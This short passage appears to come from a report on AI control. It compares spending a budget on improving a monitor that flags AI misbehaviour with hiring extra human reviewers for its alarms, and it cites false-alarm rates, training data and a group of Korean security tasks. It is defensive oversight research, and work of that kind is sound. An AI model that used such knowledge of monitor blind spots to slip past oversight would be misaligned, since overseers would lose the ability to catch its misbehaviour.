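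Improving the monitor is therefore the best use of the budget when a group of tasks could cause serious harm, triggers many false alarms, and includes enough honest work to train and test the monitor on. A better monitor may also catch misbehaviour that the old one missed, which reviewing more of the old monitor's alarms can't do. Extra reviewers are the better choice when alarms surge temporarily, or when a group has too few examples to train on, as with the Korean security tasks.
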